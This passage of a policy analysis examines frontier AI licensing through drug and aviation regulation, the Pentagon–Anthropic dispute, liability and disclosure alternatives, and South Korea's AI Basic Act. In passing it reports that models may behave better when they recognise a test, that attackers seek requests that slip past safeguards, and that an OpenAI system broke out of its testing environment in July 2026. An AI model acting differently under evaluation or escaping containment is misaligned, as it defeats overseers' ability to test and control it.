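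Under the Senate's 2024 AI bill, by contrast, a model would have been allowed unless officials found a reason to prohibit it. The choice of default matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, as is usual with frontier AI.

The FDA also used the 1962 law's new standard to review drugs that had entered the market since 1938. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Those products had stayed on the market for years, even though doctors and patients could judge them for themselves.

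Patients also die when approval delays a good drug. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had greatly reduced the number of new drugs without making them better on average. By the late 1980s, patients with AIDS were protesting outside the FDA. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return, the agency had to meet review deadlines. Federal auditors reported that the median approval time for a new type of drug fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Most of the drugs approved in 1993 had entered review before the 1992 law.

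Faster review seems to have done more good than harm. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that it had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on an extreme assumption about the drugs that companies later withdrew, they estimated that it had led to the loss of about 56,000. The deadlines may still have caused some bad decisions. Also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues found more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline, although FDA staff disputed their data.

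The fees may be as instructive for AI regulation as the approvals. Congress cut delays largely by using fees to hire more experts, without lowering the standard of proof. New York's AI office will also charge developers, but an agency may grow too close to the companies that fund it.

The statistical evidence behind drug approval transfers badly to AI. Suppose that none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain side effect. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. The trial therefore gives reasonable confidence only that the side effect is rarer than 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 could suffer it.

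A developer could run 3,000 test requests on a model and calculate the same limit. If the model then handled a billion requests, it could fail a million times and still be within that limit. The calculation also assumes the tests are a fair sample of real use. Patients do not usually try to make a drug fail, but hackers search for requests that get past a model's safeguards, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

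In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Carson Ezell found the comparison weak in several respects. For example, the product is hard to define and the possible harms are deeply uncertain. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their work, is more favourable. It argues that approval for frontier models deserves serious consideration, but recommends that governments first pursue several other measures that approval would depend on. That order makes sense, because an agency judging models without reliable tests would tend either to approve what it did not understand or to refuse almost everything.

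*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) contrasts physical harm in medicine and aviation with systemic harm in AI. But frontier models could also cause physical harm, for example by helping someone make a weapon. A more important difference is who is harmed. A bad drug mainly harms the people who take it, so their doctors can notice and report the problem. The victims of a cyberattack may have no connection to the customer who used the model and no way to know a model was involved.

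A drug company loses control of each pill it sells, but copying the pill takes a factory. The FDA can stop further sales and trace batches. An AI regulator could not do the same with published model weights, because anyone with a copy can make unlimited further copies.

### Aviation: when the maker checks itself

Leaders of the young aviation industry campaigned for the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced some certification. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they believed that aircraft could not reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. Congress created the forerunner of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* says regulation contributed to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in aviation safety. Jet engines, radar and flight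 simulators also made flying safer.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft itself, and the law lets it delegate. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on a set of certification plans, each explaining how the company will show that part of the design meets the rules. The FAA then decides which plans to check itself and which to delegate to a unit of the manufacturer's own employees, who approve work on the FAA's behalf. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA kept most of the plans at first. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

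Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when it calculated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly. Boeing had made it much more powerful during development, and an international team of regulators found that key FAA staff did not fully understand the final version.

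In September 2020 the House Transportation Committee blamed the two 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and on "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within seconds. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure.

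The inquiries did not agree that delegation itself was at fault. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it. That December, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more say over who sits in the company units, banned interference with their work, and required the FAA to examine critical assumptions about new designs before handing over the checks. This seems a reasonable reading of the evidence, since the FAA could not have done all the work itself but gave up too much of it before it understood the most dangerous part of the aircraft.

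A frontier AI regulator would face the same temptation. It would have fewer specialists than the companies, and a model can change a lot between an early test and its release. The FRONTIER Act's private auditors would be more independent than Boeing's employees, but the developer would still choose and pay them. The MAX inquiries suggest that the agency should keep enough experts to check the auditors' work and examine the most dangerous capabilities itself.

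Aviation regulators can also learn from failure more easily than an AI regulator could. A crash is obvious, flight recorders usually survive, and independent investigators publish what they find. Companies can keep an AI incident secret unless a law makes them report it. Even with complete records, an investigator may be unable to explain why a model acted as it did.

But better evidence does not guarantee a better decision. After the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so, and kept it out of service for 20 months.

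That grounding worked because every aircraft had a registered owner and needed permission to fly. A regulator could stop a model in much the same way if it runs only on its developer's computers, as Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026 showed, but nobody keeps a register of downloaded weights.

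## Would licensing protect the largest developers or miss the danger?

Licensing would give the largest developers some protection from competition, though a law can limit this by exempting smaller ones. It would also miss part of the danger, because developers abroad can publish similar models a few months later. Another objection, that a government could use its licensing power to punish AI companies for other reasons, has become harder to answer since 2023. Both sides of that argument can cite the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

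### Entry costs and regulatory capture

An approval process raises the cost of entering a market, and established companies can bear that cost more easily. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, warn that licensing AI could therefore concentrate the industry in a few large firms. They draw a comparison with the drug industry, where the median cost of bringing a new product to market was $1.1 billion in one study. That figure includes all of a drug's research and development, so it overstates the cost of a licence alone.

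The same licensing costs would burden a small developer more than a large one. If, for example, a licence cost $20 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers, that would be 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion a year and 40% for one that earns $50 million. Delay could hurt a new company even more than these costs. An established developer can keep selling its current models while it waits for approval of its next one, but a start-up with a single product earns nothing until the agency decides.

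The usual reply is to exempt small companies, as the FRONTIER Act would with its thresholds for revenue and spending. The campaign groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute also support tiered licensing, in the latter's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. Few small companies can afford to train frontier models anyway. The market is already concentrated without a licensing law, as the security think tank CNAS (2026) noted in May.

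Exempting small companies could leave dangerous models unlicensed, because a small company can build one. Guha and colleagues give OpenAI as an example. The commission that senators Warren and Graham proposed in 2023 would have licensed only companies with very large numbers of users, and OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT. A compute threshold would cover such a company more reliably than a test based on revenue or users, as long as dangerous models still need a lot of compute.

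Regulatory capture is a separate worry. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky who leaves office in January, says that technology executives fund politicians through political action committees and write the laws that regulate them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). He was replying to a post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to campaign for strong rules.

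Several proposals, including the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, contain conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff. These rules address only part of Massie's complaint because they apply to the officials who enforce a statute, not to the legislators who write it or the companies that fund their campaigns.

So far, the companies have mostly used their influence to weaken regulators. California's legislators dropped the Frontier Model Division and weakened SB 53 after companies objected, and neither change kept rivals out of the market. There is therefore more reason to fear a weak regulator than one that the largest developers designed to exclude competitors. That could change once an agency exists, because companies would then have a reason to lobby over who gets a licence.

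### Models that others can build

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that licensing could contain dangerous models at all. As Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, point out, a malicious developer can simply train a model without a licence. A government could watch data centres for large training runs, but it would have to watch ever smaller ones as training became cheaper. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, cost less than $1 million to train. It used 384 chips for 60 days:

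384 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 552,960 chip-hours

At the cloud prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, that comes to between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. Their estimate therefore holds only if the price is near the bottom of that range, though large customers usually pay less than the hourly rate. They think even a licence that covered only the most powerful models would gain "a few years" at most.

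By 2026 many users no longer needed to train a model, because Chinese developers were giving capable ones away. The Heritage Foundation's *AI*, citing Stanford's 2025 AI Index, reports that Chinese models were catching up with American ones in quality, particularly among open and semi-open systems. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and cheap to run, and they trail the best closed models by some months. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reduced their estimate of the time containment could provide from a few years to a few months.

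That is shorter than some of the proposed procedures. Under the Senate's 2024 bill, a developer that fought a refusal through a second review and an appeal could wait up to 270 days for a final answer. If open models were six months behind, anyone could download a comparable model before the case ended. An American agency could forbid cloud companies to host that model, but it could not delete the copies or rely on other governments to stop the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, finds no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

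Supporters of licensing reply that the most dangerous capabilities appear first in the newest models of a few companies, so a regulator that examines those models can warn others before the capabilities spread. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, writing that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

How much the extra months are worth depends on the danger:

- **Hacking:** Software companies can fix many flaws in a few months, although hospitals and small government agencies take longer to install the repairs.
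- **Biological weapons:** A few months is too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine, but it might be enough to tighten the checks that DNA suppliers make on their customers.
- **Loss of control:** The first accident could happen inside the company that builds the model, as in July 2026, when an OpenAI system broke out of its testing environment. A copy that appears elsewhere six months later does not make it less useful to have prevented that accident.

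Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand an attack whichever model the attacker used. Governments could pay people to find flaws in the software of schools and power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Guha and colleagues likewise argue that laboratories and their suppliers may be better targets for regulation than language models. They found that Wikipedia's pointers on creating a pandemic were much like those chatbots had given students in a 2023 exercise at MIT. That comparison is of little use for judging the far more capable models of 2026, but an attacker still needs materials and equipment.

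Resilience is the best answer to open-weight models, because it works even when nobody can withdraw the model. It helps much less against an AI system that escapes its developer's control. It also needs money and cooperation from many public bodies, which Kapoor and Narayanan admit the federal government is bad at organising.

The objections that licensing would entrench a few companies and that anyone can build models outside it partly contradict each other. If free Chinese models keep up with licensed ones, a licence would give its holder little monopoly power. But the objections could both be partly true, since an American start-up would have to obey the law while a foreign developer or a criminal could ignore it. That would be the worst result for supporters of licensing. The main way to avoid it is to require licences only for models that are clearly ahead of what anyone can download.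 The agency would have to update that threshold every few months, which is a good argument for letting it set thresholds by rule, if it can make rules that fast.

### Power over developers

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected to licensing because of the power it would give developers and regulators. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator that insisted on safety would therefore have to stop people from using the models directly and allow them only a restricted service, while the companies' own staff kept full access. If AI became extremely powerful, those with full access would too, and everyone else would have strong reasons to steal the models or to seek jobs at the companies or the regulator.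 He warned that the licensing board could become "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

Howard was responding to the licensing blueprint by Anderljung and colleagues, which would require only that severe harm be very unlikely. His argument therefore applies mainly to the few models that fail that test. The gap between insiders and customers also exists without licensing, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret for commercial reasons. A regulator might narrow that gap by inspecting how companies use their models internally.

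Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That claim is hard to defend after the July 2026 breakout, which happened during testing, before any customer was involved.

His warning about the board has held up better. The Pentagon has shown how a government might use its power over a developer for other purposes. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

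The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the two threats Hegseth made at that meeting. He could designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused to change its terms. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

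Two courts then reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under the first law was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She noted that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions she was reviewing. By then the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought the threats were inconsistent, because one would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. She accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes.

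The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law on 25 September, by two votes to one. That law covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news blog's account of the ruling, the majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic said it could not turn Claude off remotely. The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

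There is a serious case for the Pentagon's position. The appeals court majority worried that an over-restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Elected governments, not their suppliers, are normally responsible for military decisions.

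But these arguments support cancelling a contract better than they support calling the supplier a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, would have limited the law to deliberate and deceptive sabotage. She wrote that under the majority's reading, whoever replaces Anthropic must also accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, shows how much the decision depended on the word "manipulate", which the majority took to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something. On that definition, every AI developer manipulates its models, because training is a way of controlling how they behave.

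The ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and as of 20 November the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute did not involve a licensing agency, so it can support either side of the argument over creating one. Officials used procurement law against Anthropic in March and export law in June, which suggests that developers would face political pressure even without a licensing agency. A licensing statute could even help them if it required published reasons and a hearing in place of improvised orders. But the March designation left Anthropic free to sell to most private customers, although the company says it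 has lost billions of dollars in business. An agency that could withdraw Anthropic's licence could stop those sales too.

Legislators could reduce this risk by listing the grounds on which the agency may refuse or withdraw a licence. If the law let it act against any "security risk", officials could stretch those words as the Pentagon stretched "manipulate". The agency would also need to give notice before it acts. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that the government must clearly define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because constitutional rights to a fair procedure depend on that interest. Courts may still allow exceptions to prior notice. In Anthropic's case, the majority let the Pentagon hear the company's objections after the exclusion took effect, because the Pentagon had to act quickly.

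These protections would limit the agency's rulemaking power. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of government controls to say whether they would stop at open-weight models, at approval of every new release, or at restrictions on where researchers may work. A statute can set that limit, but an agency with broad rulemaking authority could later set a different one. Congress could reasonably let the agency change its tests and thresholds by rule, while keeping for itself the power to decide the grounds for refusing a licence.

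### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

OpenAI has changed its position more than Anthropic has. In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, and Microsoft soon made a similar request, as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* notes. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in a March 2025 submission to the White House it asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and protection from state laws. Two months later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In June 2026 OpenAI again proposed a federal framework, which would rely on evaluations and certified assessors.

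Anthropic has usually asked for tests and disclosure. Amodei told senators in July 2023 that new models should have to pass safety tests, some run by third parties and government experts, before release. That September the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it compared its approach to the safety testing of cars and aircraft and suggested outside audits for more dangerous models. Guha and colleagues observe that this could easily become a licensing regime. The company then became more cautious about regulators, as it showed by objecting to California's Frontier Model Division. In October 2024 it called for narrow laws that would make developers publish their safety policies, and the next year it supported SB 53, a law of this kind.

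Both companies were asking for more by the end of 2026. Baird (2026) reports in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that the leaders of the main frontier developers were calling for a slowdown and government regulation. Amodei wants democracies to "pace the frontier" with strong regulation, and would consider a pause if it was global and verifiable, according to Newsweek. "Strong regulation" could mean a licence, a compulsory audit or a tougher disclosure law, so the phrase does not commit Anthropic to supporting a licensing agency.

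Baird argues that these appeals should end the debate over whether to act, because industries rarely ask for regulation. But industries ask for it fairly often. American aviation leaders did so in the 1920s, and the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly seek regulation to keep out competitors. That motive alone does not easily explain the companies' changes of position, however. If OpenAI had mainly wanted a licence to protect itself from rivals, it would have had little reason to campaign against one in 2025, when it was much larger and better able to pay for it. A company's support for or opposition to a rule is weak evidence about whether the rule is good.

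### Alternatives to a rulemaking agency

Some critics want private companies to do most of the regulating. In this approach, called a regulatory market, the government sets a goal, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and approves private regulators to pursue it. Each developer must hire one. The private regulator writes detailed requirements and inspects the developer, and the government can withdraw its approval if it does the job badly. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed a voluntary version in which developers certified by private bodies would get some protection from lawsuits.

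Private regulators could pay market salaries and revise their requirements without notice-and-comment. But a developer may choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A regulatory market therefore still needs a government agency to set the goal, check the private regulators and dismiss bad ones, though a smaller agency than licensing needs. The FRONTIER Act gives its under secretary a similar job overseeing auditors.

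Liability law works through existing courts. If a developer has to pay for the harm its model causes, it has a reason to take precautions that no official has thought of. Hawley's AI LEAD Act takes this approach. Howard also favours liability but would apply it to people who misuse a model, because he thinks a toolmaker is not to blame for a customer's crime. His version would give developers much less reason to be careful.

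Liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage:

Expected damage: 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Most the developer can expect to pay: 0.01 × $50 billion = $500 million

The developer bears at most 5% of the expected cost, so a release that would cost society far more than it is worth could still look profitable to the developer. Compulsory insurance would help, since the insurer would examine the model before covering it, but no insurer is likely to cover $1 trillion. Victims would also have to prove that a particular model caused their loss, which may be impossible after an anonymous cyberattack.

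Disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 require the least of government. Customers, journalists and insurers can compare the safety frameworks that companies publish, and a court could hold a developer to its published promises. Howard proposes a related duty for users. Anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose the connection, and some connections would need a safety check first.

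These laws still depend on someone who can tell whether a disclosure is true. Guha and colleagues warn that some of the required information may be impossible to collect, and that agencies need technical experts to verify the rest. An attorney general's office can easily see that a company has failed to publish a framework, but it will struggle to judge whether the tests in a published framework were any good. Even an accurate disclosure may change nothing, since a developer can report that its model is dangerous and release it anyway.

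## How do South Korea and Japan use principles and decrees instead?

In South Korea and Japan, parliament has passed a framework law on AI that states aims and general duties and names a body to coordinate policy. Ministers fill in the rest through cabinet decrees, ministerial notices, plans or guidelines. Neither country created an independent regulator. The two laws differ most in enforcement. Korea's science minister can investigate a company, order it to correct a violation and fine it, whereas Japan's law only lets the government give advice and ask for cooperation.

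### South Korea's four levels of rules

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act's stated purpose is to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness (CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). A presidential council sets national strategy, and the Ministry of Science and ICT, which also promotes the AI industry, enforces the Act.

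Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's summary of the 2025 drafts, describes a hierarchy of Act, decree, notices and guidelines. The duty to keep the largest models safe runs through all four:

| Level | Who makes it | Binding? | What it adds to the safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | National Assembly | Yes | Developers must manage risks and report the results |
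| Presidential decree | The president, after cabinet discussion | Yes | The compute threshold and two other conditions |
| Ministerial notice | The science minister | Yes, within the limits of the Act and decree | How to assess risks, and what to submit and when |
| Guidelines | The science ministry | No | Methods, examples and forms |

Article 32 of the Act covers AI systems whose total training compute reaches a level set by decree rather than in the Act itself. Companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout such a system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must send the results to the science minister, who specifies how to do this work and what to submit.

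According to the law firm Shin & Kim, article 24 of South Korea's decree covers a system that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, uses cutting-edge technology and is likely to affect fundamental rights widely and significantly. Baker Botts read the draft rules as also covering systems that officials otherwise designate as frontier or high-risk. But Shin & Kim, writing after the decree took effect, reads it as requiring a system to meet all three conditions. Bae, Kim & Lee's *PUBLICATION OF DRAFT PUBLIC NOTICES AND GUIDELINES* (2025), another law firm's account of the drafts, also treats all three as required.

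As computing gets cheaper, more and more ordinary models exceed a fixed compute threshold. The decree's two extra conditions solve this problem by excluding models that are no longer cutting-edge, but the decree still doesn't cover a dangerous model trained with less compute.

South Korea's constitution allows presidential decrees on matters that an Act delegates with a specifically defined scope, and article 32 delegates the setting of a compute level. A critic could argue that the government's conditions go beyond this and narrow a duty that parliament enacted. Nobody is likely to test this argument soon, because the companies with the clearest interest in the rule benefit from the narrower version.

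At the next level, the draft ministerial notice of September 2025 defined a risk as the possibility that using a system may infringe fundamental rights or endanger public safety. Bae, Kim and Lee note that it covered only technically foreseeable cases. This limit is significant for frontier models because a developer could argue that it had no duty to assess an ability it had not foreseen, although the ministry could reply that proper testing would have revealed it.

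The ministry published its final safety guidelines on the day the Act took effect. They cover risk assessment, continuous monitoring, incident response and the submission of results, and companies can use them as a reference, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules. The draft allowed training compute to be measured by a theoretical estimate, statistical methods or hardware logs, and the choice could matter for a model close to 10²⁶ FLOP.

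Larkmoor, the invented developer whose model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would meet the compute condition. If it also met the other two, the deadlines in the draft notice would require it to send its safety results to the ministry within three months of confirming that the duty applied. It would then report once a year, as well as within a month of a material change or a newly discovered risk and within seven days of a serious incident. It could launch in Seoul without approval and before the ministry had seen any results.

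### Does the safety duty apply to any model?

In September 2025 the science ministry said that no Korean or foreign model met the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, though it expected such models to appear, according to Asia Business Daily. This is hard to reconcile with the research group Epoch AI, which had estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Such estimates are rough because developers seldom publish their figures, and the ministry may also have applied the decree's other conditions.

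As of January 2026, the duty was still expected to apply to very few advanced models, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. A ministry that relies on developers to calculate their own compute may also struggle to find a model whose developer has not come forward.

The Act's other strict category, high-impact AI, covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in ten listed areas, including energy, medical devices, police use of biometric data, hiring and lending. Companies with these systems must plan for risks, explain results where technically feasible, protect users, keep a person in charge and retain records for five years. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system could fall into both categories and face two sets of duties.

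This category also started out almost empty. Asia News Network reported that officials limited it to fully automated systems and said no domestic service qualified, although cars that drive without human supervision might later. Shin & Kim nevertheless gives recruitment and loan screening as examples of the category. A bank whose software recommends a decision for an employee to approve could reasonably be unsure which reading applies.

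The Act also lets the government add areas to the list by decree, but the government chose not to. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion article about the September 2025 draft, privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min treats this choice as evidence of reluctance to regulate and as one of several ways the ministry kept the law's scope small. More generally, parliament can give ministers the power to keep a law up to date, but the law will still go out of date if they choose not to use it.

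### Orders, fines and the grace period

If the science minister suspects a violation, officials can demand documents and inspect the company. The minister can then order the company to stop or correct the violation. Companies face fines of up to 30 million won, or a little over $20,000, for failing to tell users that a service relies on AI, failing to appoint a required representative in Korea, or ignoring an order. A developer that neglects the safety duty would therefore be fined only if it disobeyed an order to correct the violation.

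The fine is tiny for any company likely to train a frontier model. Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if, for example, their annual revenue is at least 1 trillion won. For the smallest company above that line, the maximum fine would be:

30 million won ÷ 1 trillion won = 0.00003, or 0.003% of a year's revenue

The order itself matters more. If Larkmoor offered its model in Korea without assessing the risks, the minister could cite that violation to try to stop the service. But Larkmoor would comply with article 32 if it assessed the risks, took steps to reduce them and submitted its results. The Act sets no level of danger above which a company must withhold a model, so the minister would then have to argue that Larkmoor's precautions were inadequate. Larkmoor could challenge that judgement in court.

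For now the ministry is barely using these powers. It announced a grace period for investigations, corrective orders and fines that will last until at least 22 January 2027. Shin & Kim says that until then officials will investigate only in very exceptional cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused calls to suspend the duties themselves but promised to enforce them flexibly. Companies have therefore had legal duties since January 2026, with little risk of punishment for breaking them.

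South Korea has already established its AI Safety Institute in law, as British ministers promised to do with theirs. The institute appears in article 12 of the amended Act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* shows that the science minister runs the institute, so it is not independent. Asia Business Daily reported that its work under the draft decree included verifying technical safety. The minister, not the institute, has the power to investigate companies.

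### Amendments and complaints in the first year

South Korea's parliament amended the AI Basic Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Some of the amendments took effect with the Act, but the rest needed a decree to supply details. The ministry published a draft decree on 21 May, and those amendments took effect on 21 July, according to Shin & Kim's *Advance Notice of Amendments to the AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree* (2026).

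These changes mostly helped the industry and its users. Public bodies must consider AI products first when they need a new product or service, and the government must support people who have trouble using AI. The draft decree specified who qualified for this support, adding women returning to work after a career break, job seekers, farmers, fishers and employees of small companies outside the capital region. The ministry was willing to use delegated power to widen the law here, perhaps because this would help more people without imposing new duties on anyone.

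Legislators have since proposed stricter rules. They introduced nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026, seven of which had reached the responsible committee by 7 August, according to Ahn (2026), in *About Ten Bills to Amend the AI Basic Act*, an article from the Korean news site iNews24. Three of them bear directly on the gaps in the law:

- Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party proposed letting the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Such a power could reach a dangerous model below the compute threshold.
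- Kim Hyun of the governing Democratic Party proposed making companies limit in advance what an AI agent is allowed to do, and manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems.
- Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party proposed adding AI that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact category.

The government could probably have made Jeon's change itself, using its power to add areas by decree. Other bills would relax the law. One would remove the duty to label an image when AI has only corrected its colours or generated a background.

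Companies mainly complain that they do not know what the rules mean. *Interpretation Gaps Throughout the AI Basic Act* (Jo, 2026), a report in Seoul's Electronic Times, says that 212 of the 461 online queries the ministry's help desk had received by late September (46%) concerned transparency duties such as labelling. The ministry had published detailed guidelines eight months earlier. Queries are an imperfect measure of confusion, since careful companies may ask about rules they mostly understand. But Edaily's *Six Months of the AI Basic Act* (2026) also reported that companies were complaining in July about the criteria for high-impact AI.

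In November Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, made a more basic criticism of the law. Kang said it remains unclear which companies have which duties, and that the procedures for deciding who is liable and compensating victims are inadequate when an AI system acts by itself and causes an accident. Kim (2026) reported the criticism in *How Far Does High-Impact AI Extend?* for ZDNet Korea. A decree could settle much of the uncertainty about duties, but new rules on compensation would more likely need an Act.

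Other ministries could add to the confusion, because each can propose its own AI laws for its field. On 6 November Ha Jung-woo, the full-time vice-chair of the presidential strategy body, promised common principles, based on the AI Basic Act, for ministries to follow when they write or amend laws (Electronic Times, *Ha Jung-woo on Consistent AI Legislation*, 2026). These principles would give the strategy body a practical role in regulation, although it would not become a regulator.

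### Korea's reasons and its critics

Bae, Kim & Lee says the decree and guidelines prioritize promoting industry over regulating it, following what Korea calls a "balanced model". Officials consulted industry and civic groups more than 70 times and wanted rules that were flexible and predictable. They also drew on developments in the United States, the EU and Japan.

Yang Seung-yeop, a Korean legal scholar, describes a similar compromise in *The Content of Korea's AI Basic Act and Its Limits in Social Security* (2025). Yang writes that laws dealing with a new technology's side effects usually lag behind the technology. AI was different because governments wanted to promote it early for economic reasons while controlling harms that might have no precedent. A framework law can set the general direction of both policies. Yang finds that Korea combined a European emphasis on fundamental rights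 with an American emphasis on industry, and leaned towards industry.

South Korea's position in the AI race is another reason for caution. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, argued in September 2026 that a leading country can slow down, but one that is catching up and trying to create new markets cannot. Park (2026) reported in *Deputy PM Bae Says No to Slowing AI* that he wanted to accelerate research and industrial use while having brakes that work. The government's National AI Strategy Committee's *Republic of Korea AI Action Plan* (2026), which sets policy until 2028, aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers.

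Bae gives a reason for keeping the duties light, but not for having ministers write them, since parliament could have put light duties in the Act itself. Flexibility is the better argument for decrees, and the first year gives it some support. The ministry gave companies more freedom over labelling after about four months of consultation on its draft guidelines, according to a legal update on Chambers, and did not need to return to parliament.

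Critics in Korea and abroad think the government used that flexibility to weaken the law. Civil society groups called the draft rules "virtually non-existent", while industry replied that regulation would harm competitiveness, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Min gives the most detailed criticism, arguing that the fines are nominal, the grace period works like a moratorium and the compute threshold is ten times the EU's. He expects most of the effective regulation to come from privacy law, which has a strong enforcement agency.

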